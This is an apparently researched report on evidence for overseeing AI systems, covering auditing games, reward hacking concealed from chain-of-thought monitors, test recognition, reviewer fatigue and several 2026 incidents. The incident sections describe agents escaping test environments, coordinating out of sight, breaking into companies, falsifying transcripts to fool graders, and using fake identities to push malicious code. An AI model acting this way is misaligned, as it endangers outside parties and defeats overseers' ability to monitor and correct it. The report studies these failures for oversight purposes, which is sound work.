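In the first phase, the auditors had good evidence against Cedar but set that evidence aside. They had trained probes on each model's internal activity while it role-played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, more consistently than any other model.

But the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, so they raised false alarms about Baobab. Maple's scores looked high too, because the auditors had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. With a larger set, the difference disappeared. One of Oak's probes produced scores that nobody could interpret, and the auditors rejected it after running a check on it. They couldn't be sure which signals to trust, so they gave the probes little weight.

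The probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite did much better. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 91% of their alarms would be false if one response in 1,000 were deceptive. An auditor could still use the probes to choose what to read, because deception would be nearly 90 times as common among flagged responses as among all responses.

Seth and Sankarapu also describe an earlier blind game in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals were better at uncovering its hidden objectives than a team without access to its data. The teams apparently differed in more than one kind of access, so the comparison does not show how much the tools alone helped.

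In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied access more systematically. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The auditor was an AI agent, which made it practical to audit each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right.

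| Tools the agent had | Share of audits that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools for examining or altering a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models that was easier to audit, but made almost no difference in another group.

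Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find relevant evidence without improving the audit. The agent used the tool too rarely, could not separate useful results from noise, or failed to form a guess from the evidence. The human auditors who distrusted their probes had a similar problem, because evidence does not help much until someone has established how far to rely on it.

These results seem to count against Casper and colleagues, because the best tools did not need access to the models' internals. But the agent could not train the models, and training was the most useful kind of access in the UK game. Its best tools also required more control over the format of a conversation than an ordinary chat window allows. There was something to find in every model, so the success rates do not measure false accusations, which were the UK auditors' biggest problem. The agent also ran on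 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best ones. A stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

### What a model writes while it reasons

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a checker can use it as evidence without access to the weights. If a coding model writes that it will pass a test by editing the test, the reader learns both what it did and why. The finished code might show only the edit, and only to someone who looked in the right place.

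Developers can easily lose this evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses an earlier argument that they have it through good fortune and that nothing guarantees it will last. The paper lists several ways it could disappear:

- developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, which teaches the model to write what the monitor accepts;
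- the reasoning may accidentally reach whoever, or whatever, grades the model's work;
- future models may do more of their reasoning in internal activity and less in words;
- even if developers grade only the final output, the same model writes the reasoning, so training can change both.

*OwlSight* (2026), which presents an automated monitor for written reasoning, cites earlier findings that models do not always mention everything that influenced them. It tests the monitor on reasoning that the researchers shortened and on reasoning that they reworded in more neutral terms. Either change could also happen without any intent to hide something. For example, a developer who rewards brevity to save money might lose some of the clues that a reader relied on.

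Google has published figures on how quickly the evidence can get worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

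During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common when they were becoming more common. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts at the end.

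In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

One small run shows that a developer can damage this evidence by mistake, though not how common the problem is. An outsider who reads the finished model's reasoning would have trouble noticing the damage, because a model that has stopped mentioning shortcuts may look like one that has stopped taking them. To tell the difference, the outsider would need the training records or an independent way to find shortcuts in the work itself.

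Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at this. Nobody knew that when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests because it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or do something harmful because it thinks the situation is fictional.

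*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who showed that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts resembling ordinary use. Researchers have since observed the same ability in open-weight models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

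The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways the UK AI Security Institute measures whether a model recognises tests. The unprompted measure counts how often the model mentions a test unasked, in its reasoning or its answers. For the prompted measure, the institute asks the model whether material comes from a test or from real use. A model that can recognise tests but rarely mentions them could score low on the unprompted measure and high on the prompted one.

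The unprompted measure relies on the written record, so it has the weakness that Google's accident exposed. If a new model mentions tests half as often as the old one, it may be recognising fewer of them or writing this down less often. The prompted measure does not depend on what a model volunteers, but it shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked. Neither measure shows whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

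More realistic tests should help, but the case study shows why they may not be enough. Many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks, which people probably do not give to models yet. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test, however carefully the evaluators wrote it. Researchers have also reduced test-aware behaviour by altering a model's internal activity, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, but this requires white-box access, which most outside evaluators do not have.

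### Whether explanations protect human reviewers

A human reviewer can have all the necessary evidence and still accept a bad recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why this happens. The causes include automation bias and anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

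Explanations do not reliably help, and simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations misled the clinicians choosing antidepressants. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research that may account for this result. Users rarely examine explanations in detail, and an explanation can further anchor their judgment.

Studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite also found that people judge accuracy by loosely related signs. Chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer was correct. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code that passed its tests was correct. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when the plan is misleading or the tests miss an error, which is when supervision is most needed.

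The clinician experiment is stronger evidence about explanations than the observations of programmers because it compared the same kind of decision with and without particular forms of advice, and the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. But it tested only one kind of medical choice, with limited explanations. A better explanation, such as one that points the reviewer to a fact they can check, might still improve decisions.

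Asking reviewers to think before they see the advice may work better. In the welfare agency, the official could read the file and record a provisional decision before the system showed its recommendation. This would prevent the official from anchoring on the recommendation and give the later auditor a record of the official's initial view. But Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Suppliers that compete on user satisfaction therefore have little reason to offer such systems.

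### Approval fatigue

AI agents can ask for permission so many times in one task that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified this problem, called approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability. Both companies sell agents and have little to gain from exaggerating the problem, so the admissions are credible, but they do not show how often harmful actions get through.

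Asking a person to approve more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, which are programs that decide when an agent needs a person's approval. One guard sends the reviewer five requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer is approving everything, including a malicious action.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer recognises 90% of malicious actions when there are five requests and 20% when there are 300. A guard that refers all 300 actions to the reviewer will then stop 20% of the malicious ones. A selective guard that refers only five will stop more if those five include more than about 22% of the malicious actions, since the reviewer will stop 90% of the ones referred. Below that threshold, referring everything is still safer, despite the reviewer's fatigue.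 An organisation choosing between the two guards has to measure both how well the selective guard picks out malicious actions and how quickly its reviewers tire.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that activity grows with the number of agents, and that review can become an empty routine long before any visible failure. The Singapore Consensus describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

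Mitchell and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does most of the work, the person overseeing it gets less practice, loses track of what is happening, and then approves more readily. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the reviewer's attention. The early steps of this argument go back to Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that better automation leaves operators less prepared for the rare occasions when they must take over.

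Mitchell and colleagues' position paper has no data of its own, and the studies it cites support some steps of its argument better than others. There is good reason to think that people approve inattentively, since the finding fits decades of research on automation and accounts from programmers and companies. The evidence that AI use causes a lasting loss of ability is thinner. It includes self-reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this "initial evidence", and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent.

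The last step, in which training rewards bad oversight, is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues cite related findings, such as a study in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but they do not report a case in which tired reviewers' approvals made a deployed agent worse.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person must follow a long plan while the agent carries it out. This gives reason to expect that adapting will be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Only studies that follow people over time could settle whether they do.

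### Whether checking skills decline

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus about their AI use in three rounds over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% in the first round to 96% in the third. Each round included the same four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to a question about maximising profit.

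| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants confident that they could check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Correct answers to the four problems | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

Confidence dropped in the last round, but performance barely changed. Participants gave 60 correct answers out of 83 in round three, and two more would have brought them almost level with round one. The drop in confidence was larger but still amounts to only a few people. Some participants left or joined between rounds, and no comparison group worked without AI, so the study cannot show that AI caused either change.

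It also measured only whether participants thought they could check an AI's answer, without testing whether they could find an error. Their confidence may have fallen because their skills were declining, or because experience had taught them how hard the checking was. The second explanation would be good for oversight, because reviewers who know the limits of their judgement are more likely to ask for help.

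Participants showed signs of overconfidence on the hardest problem, in round three. Of those who answered the survey question about confidence, 93.8% thought their solution was correct, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers (11 of 23) were. These figures may come from different groups, because the confidence question was meant for people who had used ChatGPT. One of the paper's tables gives the share of correct answers as 13.0% and uses it to calculate a gap of 80.8 percentage points between belief and performance, but that share is inconsistent with the underlying count of 11 out of 23.

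Hümmer and colleagues call their results exploratory and suggest a better test, which is to give people deliberately wrong AI solutions and see whether they find the errors. Repeating that test over several years, with a comparison group, would measure the decline that Mitchell and colleagues expect.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory results transfer best when they show that a method can fail. Cedar is enough to refute the claim that reading a model's answers will always expose sandbagging. Success rates transfer less well because they depend on the conditions of the experiment.

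The UK auditors' task was harder than a real audit in that an opposing team had set out to fool them, whereas many real faults are accidents. It was easier in that they had the weights, could see all the instructions given to the models, and knew what kind of fault to look for. Faults were also common, affecting two of the five models. If faulty models are much rarer in practice, a larger share of accusations would be wrong at the same false-alarm rate.

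Experiments on reviewers also tend to reduce oversight to a single choice between accepting and rejecting a machine's advice. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways people oversee agents in scientific settings: auditing the results afterwards, monitoring the agent in real time, and steering it. Steering can prevent an error that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch, so a test with only one final decision may underestimate how effectively people can oversee an agent they know well.

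Organisations can make workplace tests more like laboratory experiments by planting errors in real work, a method recommended by Mitchell and colleagues, who call the planted errors "canaries". The welfare agency could add 20 invented files with wrong recommendations to an official's queue over several months, making sure that none led to a real payment decision. If the official rejected 14 of the 20 recommendations, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The agency could combine results from several officials for a more precise estimate, and compare short queues with long ones to see when attention fails.

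Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Officials might also learn to recognise the invented files, just as models learn to recognise tests. Planted errors can measure only whether people notice what is in the file, not whether they would discover something a clerk failed to record.

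## Incidents in which records decided what could be known

After a real incident, investigators have to work out what went wrong from the records that survive. In the five cases below, four of them from 2026, the outcome depended on what was recorded, who could read it, how soon anyone understood it, and whether people could still act by then.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident.

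OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of similar behaviour well before then:

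| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents kept finding routes out through the same service in June |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
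| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about 46 days after the first of these observations. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the break-in on 20 July, about 55 days after that observation.

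Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The records existed, and some employees understood parts of them. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders of incident response on 5 and 6 July. Stopping the tests on any of the first three dates would probably have prevented the break-in, but the people who had the information did not see why it mattered.

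OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads models' chains of thought, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the comparison after it knew what had happened, which makes this incident easier to catch than a future one would be.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the intrusion by comparing records. Hugging Face had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

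It is less clear what happened to the agents' earlier messages. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company deleted the messages after the early July outage. OpenAI reported that it preserved the compromised service's storage. Both accounts can be true if staff cleared the live service and kept a copy. The messages would help show how the agents learned to cooperate.

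### Records that the agents tried to alter

METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied a broader set, chosen by searching for use of the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

To test whether the final set of about 1,300 transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it, partly because some of the agents' computing environments had restarted. Other investigators could use the same check wherever two separate records should match.

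The agents had also tried to falsify the transcripts. They wrongly believed the automated scorer would read the transcripts to see how each agent got its answer, so they looked for ways to hide cheating. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

METR could not rule out tampering that left no trace. It thought this unlikely because it would also have expected some partly successful attempts, and it found none. That reasoning is sensible, but it holds only if the agents improved gradually. Agents had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% unless OpenAI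 meant different logs. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

Even a complete record would have been too long for people to read. For its analysis, METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, and used computing credits worth about $400,000. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR corrected the errors it noticed and expects others remain, but says it could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

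OpenAI and METR also drew different conclusions about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both agree that impossible tasks helped cause the behaviour, and the records support this well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

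Most outsiders have had to rely on these two reports. US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs. In a follow-up letter, he called the company's reply insufficient and said it had failed to release them. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it learned that its agents may have used other sites to coordinate, why it had not disclosed this, and when it had told its board's safety committee. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

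### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Unlike METR, which knew which days to examine at OpenAI, Anthropic had to find out whether anything had happened at all. In July 2026 it discovered that a configuration mistake had given some of its cybersecurity tests, built by an outside partner, a live internet connection. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its prompts that it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the mistake until Anthropic introduced extra monitoring, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

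Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
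- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.

An AI agent had helped choose which transcripts to search, and it missed some. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic could not notify the people affected until it found the attack, seven months after it happened.

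Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 working years, to review them. A minute would have been far too short to review the runs behind the four incidents, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each.

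The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is a useful but limited check, because four successes in four attempts are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. Claude would also never have reviewed the transcript of an incident that left none of the signs the first scan checked for.

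The stored transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test that explanation, researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

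Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. A log of network traffic would have recorded what the model did, but researchers could not have used it to restart the model's reasoning and test the excuse. The experiments still do not settle what the model believed, and Anthropic calls its evidence from the model's internal activity weak.

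Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor is therefore safer if it can compare what a model writes about its situation with independent evidence, such as where the model's network traffic went.

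### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

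The actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. They then searched all the runs with automated scans and expert analysis to find out what else had happened.

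AISI's response was much better than OpenAI's, but it also depended on luck. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. The alert came from general security monitoring, and an agent using a more ordinary connection might have continued for longer. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

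Someone outside AISI stopped the most serious attempt. An agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer had none of AISI's logs but could inspect the proposed code and reject it, which was enough for this decision. AISI needed the full transcripts to find the other actions and to learn that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding. It still cannot say whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

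### The school in Minab

AISI published its findings within weeks. Much less is public about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026. In that war, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings on the school by 26 November.

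Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These explanations could all be true, but they assign responsibility differently. The officials may know a great deal, but they can choose what to reveal, and readers cannot check their accounts against the military's records. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be right. If the military's information about the building was out of date, software that worked as designed could still have produced a terrible recommendation.

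Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A model's maker may therefore be unable to explain how a customer used it, even after a strike that killed many people.

The rate of attack does not show how long anyone spent on the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but many officers may have worked at the same time. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need to know when someone last checked the information about the building, what the system recommended, what the approving officer saw, and what happened to any warnings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the military kept such records and is withholding them, or never made them.

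### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Horizon scandal shows how long people can wait for redress when an institution controls the only detailed records and treats them as reliable. In 1999, the state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible for the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

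In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An accused subpostmaster could see a shortfall but often had no way to find its cause.

Fujitsu kept more detailed audit data, which might have helped the defence. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and noted no sign in many of the cases that the Post Office had obtained this data for the trial. The court also cited a lawyer's 2013 advice that recorded an instruction to destroy minutes of a call about Horizon's problems.

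Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. This presumption hurt the subpostmasters, who lacked the records that might have revealed the system's faults. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. By then some people had served prison sentences, and others had died.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Records | Who could read them | Time until someone understood | What people could still do |
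|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Most of the agents' reasoning, actions and messages | OpenAI, and later the investigators it invited | About 55 days from the first observation | Contain the damage; earlier warnings had offered chances to prevent it |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of the tests | Anthropic | About seven months for the January incident | Notify the people affected and repair the tests |
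| AISI | Transcripts and security alerts | AISI; the maintainer saw only the proposed code and public activity | Up to about three days | Stop the tests; the maintainer had already refused the code |
| Minab | Not publicly known | The US military, and possibly its suppliers | No public findings almost nine months after the war began | Investigate and assign responsibility, but not save the children |
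| Horizon | Unreliable accounts, with fuller audit data at the supplier | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request | About 20 years until the High Court's findings | Quash convictions and pay compensation |

The three AI testing cases had the best records and the shortest delays, but this does not prove that records caused the difference. AI companies and a technical institute can search transcripts much more easily than a subpostmaster can challenge the Post Office, and they had fewer legal reasons than the Post Office to deny a fault. OpenAI had more information in May than the maintainer ever had, yet the maintainer made the better decision. Records shorten the delay only if they reach someone who is willing and able to act on them.

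The cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to discover an incident that leaves a record. Suppose 100 incidents occur and half leave usable records. If investigators discover 60% of the incidents with records and 4% of those without, they will know of 32 incidents, and 30 of those, or 94%, will have left records. Someone who studied only the known incidents would conclude that records are nearly always available. Discovery also probably takes longer on average than the known cases suggest, because incidents that nobody discovers have no delay to measure.

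Incident counts have the same weakness. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results. That is a minimum, and it will tend to rise when companies search harder. Anthropic's own count rose from three to four because it found an earlier incident in a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

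Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters nearly left no usable record, because logging had stopped along with the filters. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people could use the models without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. Staff could look for misuse afterwards only because the raw transcripts still existed. Without them, Anthropic could have repaired the filters but would have had little way to find out whether anyone had exploited the gap.

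## Trials of outside evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI held nearly all the records of the 2026 testing incidents, and outsiders saw them only afterwards and by invitation. An embedded evaluator, who is an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, documents and staff, could look for problems earlier. The evaluator reads what the company will not publish and tells the public what it means. Whether this works depends on how much the evaluator can see, whether they can publish bad news, and whether the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results.

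METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has tried several versions of the idea. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Assessing whole companies covers models that are never released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which a test tied to a product launch would miss.

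### The pilot at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first trial, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

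METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

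In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. The episode does not quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but it makes the finding look less speculative than it might have in March.

METR also drew on an exercise suggested by an Anthropic employee. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities there too.

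A successful attack is good evidence because it does not depend on the company's description of its defences. A repair is harder to confirm. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but that METR has not verified this.

### What the pilot's terms left out

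METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the pilot's report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required it. The companies got a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

But a company could leave without readers knowing at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Such exits can make an industry look safer than it is, even if everything published is true. Suppose ten companies joined such an exercise, four had serious problems, and two of those four withdrew. Readers would see serious problems at two of eight companies, a rate of 25% instead of 40%.

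Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not always tell readers.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on abilities or safety.

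Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is worse for the public, because a customer or regulator would particularly want to know which of the four companies had the worst safeguards, and that company gains most from the omission. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments. A reader who commented on the published summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

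### The pledges of September 2026

After the July incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors followed. The White House Accord, signed later that month, added a general promise by several companies to use outside auditors.

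That same month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic still works with the UK AI Security Institute, and a company may have good reasons to turn down a particular test. But when testing is voluntary, a company can choose who evaluates its models.

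On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, and hoped instead that evaluators would come to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

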